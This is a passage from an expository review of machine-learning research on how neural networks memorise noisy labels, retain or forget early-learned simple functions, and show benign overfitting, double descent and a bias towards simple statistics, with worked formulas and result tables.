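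The looser condition allows the signal weight to start as low as −n^0.99, which is only reasonable for extremely large training sets. With n = 100 and p = 0.1, the condition allows starts down to about −95, but any start below −80 leaves the final signal weight negative.

So the model contains both kinds of retention. The data support the signal weight, while the unused tag weights keep their starting values. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the performance correlation will barely decrease if training starts at the simple function. That is correct, but starting at zero or at the opposite of the simple function works just as well, provided the tag weights are small.

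The linear model may also make retention easier than it is in real networks. The signal has its own coordinate from the start, which no later update can use for anything else, and each piece of noise has its own coordinate too. In a deep network, the same hidden units may have to represent both the simple function and the memorised exceptions.

### Room to absorb noise

A separate line of theory concerns when a model can fit noisy labels without harm. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the minimum-norm interpolator, the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared weights that fits all the training data. Gradient descent started from zero ends at this solution, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes. From any other start, it ends at the interpolating solution closest to that start.

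The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two "effective ranks" for the directions left over after the k strongest:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

If m leftover directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. If σ² is the variance of the label noise, fitting that noise adds an expected error, up to constant factors, of

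σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the error from estimating the k* strong directions from n noisy examples. The second is the error from fitting the noise with the weak directions, and it is small when there are many more weak directions than training examples, because a new input then overlaps little with the particular directions the model used to fit the noise. If k* is more than some fixed fraction of n, the added error is at least a constant multiple of σ², so overfitting isn't benign.

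The tag model fits this picture, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because the theorem assumes inputs built from independent components without heavy tails. The model's signal has a variance of 1 and each tag has a variance of 1/(d − 1), so k* is 1 and R₁ is d − 1. With n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.0001. A direct calculation gives the same second term. When training starts from zero, the squared weights of the training examples' tags average 0.36, the same as the noise variance, and a new example has one of those tags with probability n/(d − 1).

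The signal also has to stand out from the directions that absorb the noise. If all million directions had the same variance, the noise would be hidden just as well, but the minimum-norm solution would recover only about n/d of the signal. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also require r₀, the effective rank of the whole input, to be small compared with n. The two requirements are in tension because hiding the noise takes many weak directions, while recovering the signal requires limiting their total variance.

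How often both conditions can hold depends on the setting. For infinite-dimensional inputs with fixed variances of the form λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, n. Then overfitting can be benign even if the variances fall off exponentially, as long as every direction also has a little extra variance, and the total of that extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The tag model belongs to this second setting.

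Researchers call overfitting that isn't benign "tempered" if fitting the noise adds a lasting but limited error, and "catastrophic" if the error grows without bound as the training set grows. The lower bound above rules out benign overfitting but doesn't show which of these two occurs. The outcome can also depend on how the size of the weight vector is measured. For solutions that minimise the sum of absolute weights, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* reports that benign overfitting can behave very differently for Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs, so a result proved for Gaussian data may not hold for other data.

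In this theory, training starts from zero, so there is no early function to preserve, and everything useful in the final predictor comes from the data. The theory therefore shows that a model can fit noise harmlessly without preserving an early function. It doesn't cover training that starts from a bad function.

### Two networks with the same training accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues compared a good and a bad starting point for a small network with three layers of 100 units. The inputs were points in the plane, labeled by a linear rule with 10% label noise. They got the good starting point by training for 100 steps from random weights. They got the bad one by training on the real training set together with extra generated points that had random labels. Both networks then classified 88% of the real training points correctly.

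After further training on the real data alone, networks from both starts fitted the training set, but those from the bad start didn't improve at all on new data. Training accuracy therefore didn't indicate how accurate a network would be on new data, and training on the real data didn't bring the network back to the line.

The tag model suggests why. A network that fits random points has a complicated boundary in the gaps between the real training points, and those gaps are like the unused tags because they produce no training error. But the evidence comes from one pair of networks on a two-dimensional problem, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't report either network's accuracy on new data.

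### Image networks that first learned random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) ran a much larger test in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of every training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted the random labels or stopped improving, then started ordinary training on the correct labels from its weights. They did this for four architectures on four image datasets, with five runs of each setup.

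Plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy in nearly every case, about as fast from the bad start as from random weights, but test accuracy differed between the two starts. The table shows the results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, where "weight penalty" pushes the network towards small weights, as weight decay does.

| Training method | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from the bad start | Gap in points |
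|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| Weight penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

The first row is strong evidence for memory. Both networks fit the same correct labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images differs by almost 29 points because of what one of them learned beforehand. On CIFAR-100 the gap reached about 40 points. Using more randomly labelled copies increased the damage, quickly at first and then more slowly, but had no effect on networks trained with all three additions.

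Still, 56% is far above the 10% expected from a network that has learned only random labels. If the bad start was at chance, plain SGD recovered about three fifths of the improvement it makes from random weights. So the data moved the network towards a function that generalises, but stopped moving it before it got there. This result mixes support and memory, as in the tag model, where the data repair the signal weight but leave the unused tags unchanged.

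How far the weights moved fits this account. Liu and colleagues measured this distance as the size of the change in the weights divided by the size of the final weights. Plain SGD moved this ResNet by 0.95 from random weights, but by only 0.21 from the bad function. They interpret this as SGD doing just enough to "fix up" a bad model. With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12.4. That number may overstate the change, because a weight penalty shrinks the final weights, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio even if the direction of the weights changes little.

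Augmentation helps by creating training errors where the original images produced none, so the data constrain more of the function. A weight penalty shrinks weights that the data no longer support. In the tag model, it would push the unused tag weights towards zero while the data held the signal weight near 0.79. Momentum closed nearly the whole gap by itself, which is harder to explain because it neither adds examples nor penalises large weights. One likely reason is that momentum of 0.9 makes the effective step about ten times larger when successive gradients agree. Liu and colleagues note that unusual learning-rate schedules might also force plain SGD out of a bad start.

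These results support one half of Nakkiran and colleagues' proposal, that plain SGD tends to stay near a function it has already learned. They count against a stronger reading, that SGD has a general preference for simple functions strong enough to undo a bad start, because SGD stays near complicated functions too. If the same stability protects an early linear classifier, the classifier survives because it was learned first. The experiments don't test this directly, because none of these networks started from a simple function that generalised.

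### How long training remembers the starting weights

Real networks normally start from random weights, not from weights trained on random labels. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the initial random weights in a nine-layer ResNet. Across 25 scales, test accuracy varied by 26.5 points under plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128, and by 4.3 points under Adam. Under a tuned SGD recipe, they compared only the smallest and largest scales and found no difference in test accuracy.

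These figures come from the point in each run with the lowest validation loss, which is often well before the end. For plain SGD, measuring at the end instead makes little difference. After all 300 epochs, networks started at the smallest and largest scales still differed by 24.4 points in validation accuracy. At the largest scale, accuracy rose only from 59.5% when the network first fitted its training data to 61.2% at the end. With Adam, it rose from 79.9% to 86.3% over the same period. A network can therefore keep improving after it fits all the training labels, because the loss it minimises stays above zero even when every answer is correct. How much it improves depends on the optimiser.

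Das and colleagues use a two-weight example to explain why the scale of the starting weights can survive training. A network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. If it trains in infinitely small steps, the quantity a² − b² never changes. Suppose the correct product is 1 and both weights start positive. Training ends at a = b = 1 if a² − b² starts at 0, but at about a = 1.82 and b = 0.55 if it starts at 3. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights even after the training error reaches zero.

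Finite steps, weight penalties and adaptive optimisers all break this conservation, at different speeds. Das and colleagues propose a "clock" for each, where η is the learning rate, b now stands for the batch size, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the sums run over all training steps:

- for plain SGD, (1/b) Σ η²
- for a weight penalty, λ Σ η
- for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, Σ η

Since η is squared in the first clock, the clock runs very slowly at low learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, it reached only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, and the spread in test accuracy was about 26 points in both cases. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, it reached 4.7, and the spread fell to 9.7 points. The weight-penalty clock shows a similar threshold. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the spread was 17.4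 points at a clock value of 0.94 and 0.9 points at 4.7. Das and colleagues derive these clocks from linear networks and use them to organise the results, but don't claim to have proved that they hold for ResNets.

The 2019 experiments ran at the slow end of this scale. Nakkiran and colleagues trained on images with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64. Over the lengths of their plotted runs, the first clock comes to roughly 0.0007 for the digits, 0.001 for the first five classes against the last five, and 0.003 for animals against objects. The ResNet lost almost none of its memory at these values. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it supports the possibility that memory alone produced the plateau. Nakkiran and colleagues mention preliminary experiments suggesting that their results didn't depend on leaving out regularisation, but report no figures.

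### Scale is not function

The spread that Das and colleagues measured reflects a lasting effect of the initial weight scale, not of an early function. In the two-weight example, the final weights depend on their starting values, but both outcomes multiply the input by exactly 1.

The opposite can happen as well, with the same learned function underneath and very different test accuracy on top. Suppose the tag weights in the linear model start as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. For a large training set and p = 0.1, the signal weight still ends near 0.8, and accuracy on new data is

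0.1 + 0.8 Φ(0.8/τ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives 90% for τ = 0.1, 73% for τ = 1 and 60% for τ = 2.5. The model has learned and kept the simple function equally well in all three cases. Test accuracy falls because leftover random weights drown it out.

A weight penalty multiplies each unused weight by roughly e^(−λΣη), so it would remove those leftovers on about the schedule that Das and colleagues observed. At a clock value of 0.94, a starting scale of 2.5 shrinks to about 0.98, and the model's accuracy rises from 60% to about 73%. At 4.7, the scale is close to zero and accuracy is back at 90%. These numbers are close to the ResNet's partly by luck, since the model has two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. But the ResNet results are compatible with networks that learned the same useful pattern from every start and differed in how much random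 function remained on top of it. Das and colleagues didn't compare any network with its own earlier linear classifier, so their data can't show whether this happened.

There is also some evidence that what a network learns first can still affect it strongly after the effect of its initial weight scale has mostly faded. In their plain SGD runs on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, which puts the first clock at about 4.6. Das and colleagues also ran plain SGD with that batch size and initial rate, and there the clock reaches about 7.3 ignoring the gradual decay of the rate, or less than 3 including it. The spread due to weight scale in the Das runs was down to 8.1 points, while the gap due to a bad early function in the Liu runs was still 28.8 points. The two studies used different ResNets and very different disturbances, so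 the clocks are only loosely comparable.

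## Training on wrong labels after the pattern is learned

In the experiments on bad starting points, networks learned random labels first and correct ones second. Ordinary training on noisy labels tends to reverse this order, so the network learns the true pattern first and then has to memorise labels that contradict it. This is the most direct test of whether an overfitting network retains what it learned first, because it can now reduce its training loss by abandoning some of its earlier correct answers.

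### Two groups of examples and a yardstick

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", and that early in training the network classifies it as a cat. A network that interpolates must fit the label "dog", so its accuracy on mislabelled photographs, measured against their true labels, falls to zero. This is forgetting in the predictive sense, but it would happen even in a network that kept its early function everywhere else. Fitting the wrong labels does not require the network to change its predictions on new photographs of cats. If it starts classifying those as dogs, memorisation has damaged the general pattern.

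The test labels also have to be clean. In the solvable linear model with 10% of labels flipped, accuracy on new data stayed at 90% only because 10% of the new labels were flipped too. Measured against clean labels, it would have been close to 100%.

Two extremes provide a yardstick. If memorised errors stay isolated, error on clean test labels doesn't change. At the other extreme, errors spread as they do in a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. A fresh example then picks up a wrong label whenever its neighbour has one, and error rises to about p, or 20% when p = 0.2, provided that the rule would make few errors with clean labels. A simple measure of the spread is

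s = (test error after memorisation − test error before) / p

which is 0 for isolated errors and about 1 for the nearest-neighbour rule. It can also fall outside this range. A network that goes on learning real patterns while it memorises can have a negative s. The linear model also allowed a classifier that fitted every training label with its signal weight reversed. With 10% noise, that classifier gets almost every clean test label wrong, so its s is about 10.

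Many experimenters replace labels at random, so some of the replacements happen to be correct. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the share of all labels that end up wrong as r − r/K, where r is the share replaced and K is the number of classes. Replacing 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, therefore makes 36% of all labels wrong (p = 0.36). In a two-class problem, only half the replaced labels are wrong.

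### Test accuracy falls as networks fit the noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained fully connected networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, after replacing between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. In both cases, accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. So the networks learned the general pattern first, and memorising the wrong labels damaged it somewhat. This rules out perfect isolation, but the paper shows the accuracies only as curves, without the figures needed to calculate s.

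Noisier training sets also gave lower peaks. Only the fall from the peak counts as forgetting, because a network can't forget what it hasn't yet learned.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how close the decision boundary came to the data by searching near each image for an input that the network classified differently. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The share of images with such an input nearby rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. A network can therefore keep its answer on an image but change its answers on nearly identical ones, which test accuracy wouldn't reveal.

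A network's size may affect how far the errors spread. On MNIST, networks had to be larger to reach the best held-out accuracy when the training set contained noise. Arpit and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without interfering with the real pattern. But they found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reproduces the basic finding. At every noise level, networks at first improved on clean test labels and eventually fitted nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones. Final test accuracy was lower when more of the training labels were wrong.

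### Following the mislabelled examples

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked correctly labelled and mislabelled training examples separately. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. For each mislabelled image, they recorded whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong label or some third class. The network predicted the true class for many of these images early in training, but by the end it had memorised the wrong labels.

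They explain the switch through the gradient of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. As in the linear model, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its remaining error. At first these errors are similar for all examples, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction. Later, as the network fits the correctly labelled examples, their contribution shrinks and that of the wrongly labelled examples grows.

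The network can still keep the pattern, because the opposing pushes from correct and wrong labels can balance, as they did on the signal weight in the linear model. For a feature that all cat photographs share, the pushes cancel when the network's average predicted probability of "cat" on those photographs equals the fraction labelled correctly, 1 − p. If p is 0.36, that average is 0.64, so "cat" is still by far the most likely of the ten classes. To memorise the wrong labels, the network needs features that single out individual photographs, as the tags did. The harm to its predictions on new examples then depends on how often those features appear in them.

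Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that the two stages also occur in a linear classifier trained on two noisy clusters of points. At some point in training, the classifier is more accurate on the mislabelled examples than it was at the start, but with further training it memorises all the wrong labels. It memorises them mostly along directions orthogonal to the one that separates the true classes. The theorem covers only the training examples, so it doesn't establish that accuracy on new examples falls.

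Their remedy adds a term to the loss that ties the network's outputs to a running average of its own earlier outputs. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training. The 81.9% figure comes from earlier work, and Liu, Razavian and colleagues don't state which epoch it refers to. If it is the final accuracy, the test error is 18%, about half of what a nearest-neighbour rule would produce. If it is the best accuracy during training, it provides no evidence about forgetting, and the gain comes from learning more rather than forgetting less.

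*Reason to Rote* (2025) provides a much cleaner case, using arithmetic. The training data included sums with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the true answer, 5485 in this example, on nearly 100% of the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen those answers in training. They then began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end, they reproduced almost all the wrong labels and correctly answered almost all the other training sums and new sums. They had abandoned their earlier answers almost only on the mislabelled sums.

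It probably matters that one exact rule covers every sum, while a photograph offers many partial clues. A model that has learned the addition rule needs no further patterns, and any wrong answer is clearly an exception to it. A mislabelled photograph, however, shares some of its clues with new photographs.

Real labelling mistakes may be harder to isolate than artificial ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for CIFAR images and found that networks memorised human errors more easily than artificial errors that occurred at the same rate. People tend to mislabel images that are ambiguous or misleading. A network may never have classified such an image correctly, and it is likely to make the same mistake on similar new images. Results for random noise therefore may not hold for ordinary messy data.

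### Test error that worsens and then recovers

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises as the network fits the noise, and then falls again as training continues. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits another 2019 paper by Nakkiran and colleagues with first reporting this in deep networks. The 2022 paper also reproduced the effect in convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, but only in networks wide enough to fit the whole training set.

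The recovery suggests that a network can repair the damage while still fitting every wrong label. In the same experiments, the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input rose and fell with the test error. The network may first fit the wrong labels crudely, disturbing its output over a wide area around each mislabeled input, and later shrink that area.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains the second fall in test error differently. It treats the error as a sum of parts that the network learns at different speeds. Each part falls and then rises as the network overfits, but at different times, so the sum of two such parts can fall, rise and fall again. The paper found this effect in a five-layer convolutional network with 20% label noise, and argues that networks too small to fit all their data can show it too. If this explanation is right, the second fall may happen because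 the network is still learning slow patterns after damaging the fast ones, not because it has regained anything. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the individual test images lost and gained, with a measure like the forget fraction.

Whether the recovery is complete depends on the amount of label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained networks of several widths with up to 10% label noise, averaging over ten random seeds. In the wide networks with 10% noise, the first minimum in test error was lower than the second, so the networks ended up worse than before memorisation and s was positive. With 2.5% to 5% noise, test error still rose in the middle of training but was lowest at the end, so there was no net loss and s was zero or negative.

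With no added noise, test error in that study fell steadily. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022), however, found a faint peak in test error without added noise, in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a much clearer one with 20% noise. Added label noise may therefore not be necessary, but it makes the effect far larger.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied a network's hidden layers separately from its final layer, which turns the last hidden layer's activity into class scores. At many points in training, they fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to the last hidden layer. In their example of double descent, the probe was more accurate on clean labels than the network itself, for both training and test images. The hidden layers therefore still held information about the true classes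 that the final layer wasn't using well. This is partial evidence against forgetting in the internal sense, even though the network's answers had already become worse.

But the hidden layers were also damaged. While the network's test accuracy fell, the probe's accuracy stopped improving. Chou and colleagues also projected the hidden activity onto random subspaces and measured how many dimensions they needed to keep the classes separable by a flat boundary. The number rose, which means the separation had become more fragile. During the recovery, the wrong labels had the greater influence on updates to the final layer. Chou and colleagues describe this as a second stage in which a spurious signal takes over, but it isn't clear from their account why test accuracy improves at the same time.

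*On information captured by neural networks* (2023) reviews earlier studies that also found partial survival inside the network. Memorising wrong labels clearly reduced test performance, but useful representations survived, especially in the early layers. Some networks fit wrong labels with little effect on their other predictions. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) compared three fully connected networks' predictions on mislabelled training examples with both the true and the wrong labels. It reports that the networks fitted the wrong labels well but still reached benign overfitting, in which a network generalises well despite fitting noisy data.

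Double descent may be rare outside experiments designed to produce it. Chou and colleagues note that its clean, extreme forms typically require unusual training recipes, and in their example it disappeared when they removed the label noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the better-known version, in which test error changes with the number of parameters, generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

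### A rule and its exceptions in the same network

In most networks, it is hard to check whether the general solution survives alongside the memorised errors, because nobody knows what that solution looks like inside the network. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, chose a task where the solution is known. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to take two whole numbers, m and n, and output the remainder when m + n is divided by 97. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and replaced 35% of the training labels at random.

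A network can solve this task with waves. If the weights into and out of hidden unit k follow a cosine of frequency σₖ, and there are N units with suitably varied phases, the score for a candidate answer q is approximately

f_q(m, n) = (1/N) Σₖ cos(2π σₖ (m + n − q) / 97)

When q is the right answer, every cosine equals 1, and so does the score. For any other q, the cosines largely cancel. The general solution therefore has a recognisable signature, which is that the weights of each unit are periodic. Doshi and colleagues measured this by splitting each unit's weights into frequencies, with strengths cⱼ, and calculating

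IPR = Σⱼ |cⱼ|⁴ / (Σⱼ |cⱼ|²)²

This "inverse participation ratio" is 1/97 if the weights use all frequencies equally, and close to 1 if they use only one.

Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both its training labels, including the wrong ones, and clean test pairs. With more than a third of the labels wrong, s was close to zero. The hidden units fell into two groups, one with high periodicity and one with low.

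Doshi and colleagues tested what each group did by removing units one at a time. When they removed the least periodic units first, the network stopped giving the memorised wrong answers but stayed accurate on test pairs and correctly labelled training pairs. Removing the most periodic units first reduced its accuracy on test pairs, but it still gave the memorised wrong answers. The rule and the exceptions therefore depended largely on different units. This is strong evidence that a network can memorise exceptions while keeping its general solution intact, both internally and in its predictions.

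Weight decay removed the memorised exceptions but not the rule. At a setting of 15, training accuracy settled near 65% because the network gave the true answer even on the mislabelled pairs. That setting is extreme, since at the learning rate used it shrinks every weight by 15% per step. The rule probably survived because thousands of examples support the periodic weights, while only one supports each memorised exception. This is the expected result if continued support from the data helps preserve what a network has learned. At a setting of 20, the network lost the rule too. It first generalised, then fell to chance as its weights shrank towards zero.

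With very noisy labels or too few training pairs, the network memorised everything and did no better than chance on new pairs. The experiment also tests whether a rule and memorised labels can coexist more directly than it tests whether the network retains a rule it learned first. Networks on this task usually memorise first and find the rule later, which is known as grokking. The arithmetic models in *Reason to Rote* are better evidence that a rule survives later memorisation.

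A follow-up suggests that the division between units isn't always so clear. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, also trained two-layer networks on arithmetic with noisy labels, and found that the networks memorised wrong labels faster than they learned the clean data. A general internal component still formed, but the need to fit the wrong labels suppressed its effect on the output, so the behaviour was partly missing.

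Liu and Lu then tried to extract the general part by selecting a subset of units, without using knowledge of the task. The extracted subnetwork generalised better than the full network, but not as well as the solution they recovered by filtering for the right frequencies. They conclude that the general structure is spread across many units. Removing units can therefore underestimate how much of a rule has survived, particularly on tasks where nobody knows which frequencies to look for.

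### Exceptions taught after a rule

Random wrong labels follow no pattern that a network could learn. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied consistent exceptions in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. Participants sorted cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs had three features with two versions each, which makes eight kinds. One feature gave the right answer for six kinds, and the other two kinds were exceptions.

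The experimenters trained 207 people and 207 small networks. They trained each network on the same 240 trials, in the same order, as one of the people. Under the "simple-to-complex" curriculum, the share of trials that were exceptions to the rule rose from zero in the first block to half in the fifth. For a control group, it stayed at 25%. Networks on the curriculum at first learned the rule so firmly that their accuracy on exceptions fell to about 22%, far below chance.

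Immediately after training, the curriculum networks did better on exceptions than the control networks but 2.4 percentage points worse on the bugs that followed the rule. The exceptions could have damaged the learned rule, or the loss could have been temporary, since half of the networks' most recent trials had been exceptions. To check, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues retrained all the networks with an extra "washout" block of 48 trials, a quarter of them exceptions, so that every group finished on the same mixture.

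| Curriculum compared with control | Accuracy on exceptions, no washout | Accuracy on exceptions, after washout | Accuracy on rule bugs, after washout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | +6.3 points | +4.0 points | −0.1 points |

After washout, the gain on exceptions remained (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 4.8 points), but the loss on rule bugs had disappeared (−0.4 to +0.1). These differences understate the effect on the networks, because the scoring treated 30% of responses as random guesses to match human lapses. Without that assumption, the 4.0-point gain on exceptions would be about 5.7 points.

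The networks therefore seem to have kept the rule and learned the exceptions in addition to it. Their hidden activity fits this account. At the end of the original training, rule-following good and bad bugs were about equally far apart in the curriculum and control networks, but the two exceptions were further apart in the curriculum networks, along a separate direction. Only the networks went through the washout, but people showed no loss of the rule even without one. On the final test, people who had followed the curriculum did better than the control group on both rule-following bugs and exceptions.

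This is stronger evidence that the data sustained the rule than that the networks retained a memory of their starting point, because rule-following bugs made up at least half of every block. The reverse curriculum removed this kind of support for exceptions. Its networks saw many exceptions early and none in the last block, and they were 12.9 points worse on exceptions than the control networks. The difference disappeared after the washout brought the exceptions back.

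The study can't show how far exceptions spread to fresh inputs, because the networks trained on all eight kinds of bug. It does show that keeping a simple function can hinder later learning. In a second experiment, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues first trained networks on a different set of bugs, using either a one-feature rule or a rule that combined two features. When these networks then learned the rule with exceptions, without a curriculum, those that had started with the one-feature rule reached 70.8% on the exceptions late in training, compared with 73.8% for the others. Training on the one-feature rule had reduced their hidden activity to almost a single dimension, which preserved little information about the features they needed to recognise the exceptions.

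## Networks that lose an early skill on simplified data

The curriculum networks kept their rule on the bugs they had trained on. But to detect behavioural forgetting, researchers need inputs on which the early and late functions are likely to differ. They can, for example, build artificial images or text containing only the patterns that a simple function could use.

### Averages first, correlations next

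A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The mean of a class is the average of each number over all the photographs in it. The covariance measures how strongly each pair of numbers rises and falls together. The mean and covariance are low-order statistics, of first and second order. Higher-order statistics describe how three or more numbers vary together.

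In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt call the tendency to use low-order statistics before higher-order ones the distributional simplicity bias. To test for it, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial copies of the dataset, each time from the same starting weights, and measured accuracy on real photographs. The crudest copy preserved only the mean and covariance of each class. For about 50 steps, the network trained on it was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. For two more realistic copies, made with image generators, this held for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

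The order also appeared in a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, so it doesn't depend on random starting weights. But this design can't detect forgetting, because it doesn't test whether a network trained on real photographs later loses its ability to classify the crude ones.

Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron separating two classes. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then rotate to account for the covariance within each class, and finally respond to higher-order statistics. The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line throughout, so a model can use more complex statistics without computing a more complex kind of function. But a neuron has only one set of weights, so it has to replace its first rule to learn the next.

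Suppose, as a made-up example, that two pixels average 1 and 0.5 in class A, and −1 and −0.5 in class B. Within each class, each pixel follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and shared lighting gives the two a correlation of 0.8. A rule based only on the means adds half the second pixel to the first. A rule that also uses the covariance doubles the first pixel and subtracts the second, because the second pixel mostly measures the lighting and subtracting it cancels part of the lighting's effect.

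If w holds the rule's weights, m the averages for class A and Σ the covariance, the rule's accuracy is

Φ(w·m / √(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

| Rule | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on images with independent pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Early: first pixel + ½ × second pixel | 80.9% | 86.8% |
| Later: 2 × first pixel − second pixel | 86.8% | 74.9% |

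The images in the last column have the same averages but no shared lighting. The later rule gains six points on real images and loses twelve on the simplified ones. An improvement on real data can therefore cause behavioural forgetting by itself.

### Testing networks on simplified images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design of Refinetti and colleagues. They trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones throughout training:

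1. Train a network on real images and save copies of it along the way.
2. Calculate the low-order statistics of each class.
3. Generate artificial images that match those statistics and are otherwise as random as possible, and label each with the class whose statistics it has.
4. Measure the accuracy of every saved copy on the artificial images.

"As random as possible" means that the images come from the distribution with the highest entropy among all those with the required statistics. If only the mean and covariance are fixed, this is a Gaussian distribution. Belrose and colleagues also made a version that kept every pixel value within the range of a real image. For a first-order test, they drew each pixel value independently from that pixel's values across images in the class, which removes nearly all the relationships between pixels.

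They motivate the test by writing a network's average loss as a series. For an input with a single number x and mean m, it begins

E[L(x)] = L(m) + ½ L″(m) E[(x − m)²] + ⅙ L‴(m) E[(x − m)³] + …

Each term multiplies a statistic of the data by a measure of how sharply the network's loss curves around the mean input. Early in training, the shrinking factors ½, ⅙ and so on should make the later terms small. If the first few terms account for nearly all the loss, the network should do equally well on any data with the same low-order statistics. Training can then increase the network's sensitivity to higher-order statistics, probably in roughly ascending order. Belrose and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition and do not prove it.

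The test used two modern image architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, in five sizes each. A third network, RegNet-Y, was trained with a different optimiser to check that the results didn't depend on the training recipe. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 larger photographs in ten classes. The main networks trained for 65,536 steps with batches of 128, which is about 168 passes through CIFAR-10.

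On most datasets, accuracy on the artificial images rose early in training and then fell. It peaked earlier and at a lower level on the first-order images than on the second-order ones. On some datasets, some networks were briefly more accurate on the independent-pixel images than on real test images, as the early rule is in the two-pixel example. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images was often below the 10% expected from random guessing.

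This is clear evidence of behavioural forgetting, because the same network classified these inputs correctly early in training and incorrectly later. Accuracy below 10% also suggests more than a loss of information. A network that gave the same answer to every artificial image would score exactly 10% on ten equally common classes, so the late networks must have systematically linked some of these images to the wrong classes. The change of rule in the two-pixel example can't produce below-chance accuracy, because the later rule always scores above chance on the independent-pixel images.

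The loss depended strongly on the dataset. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, accuracy fell very little. Belrose and colleagues think this is because the mean and covariance are enough to make realistic images of digits and clothing. The artificial MNIST digits are clearly recognisable, while the artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes. On SVHN, by contrast, no network ever did better than chance on the first-order images, probably because house numbers come in so many colours and fonts.

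The difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 fits the hypothesis that simple functions survive because the data continue to support them. Artificial digits resemble real ones, so training on real digits still reinforces correct classification of the artificial ones. The artificial CIFAR-10 images resemble nothing in the training set, so the network can change how it classifies them without increasing its training loss.

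### Giving one class the statistics of another

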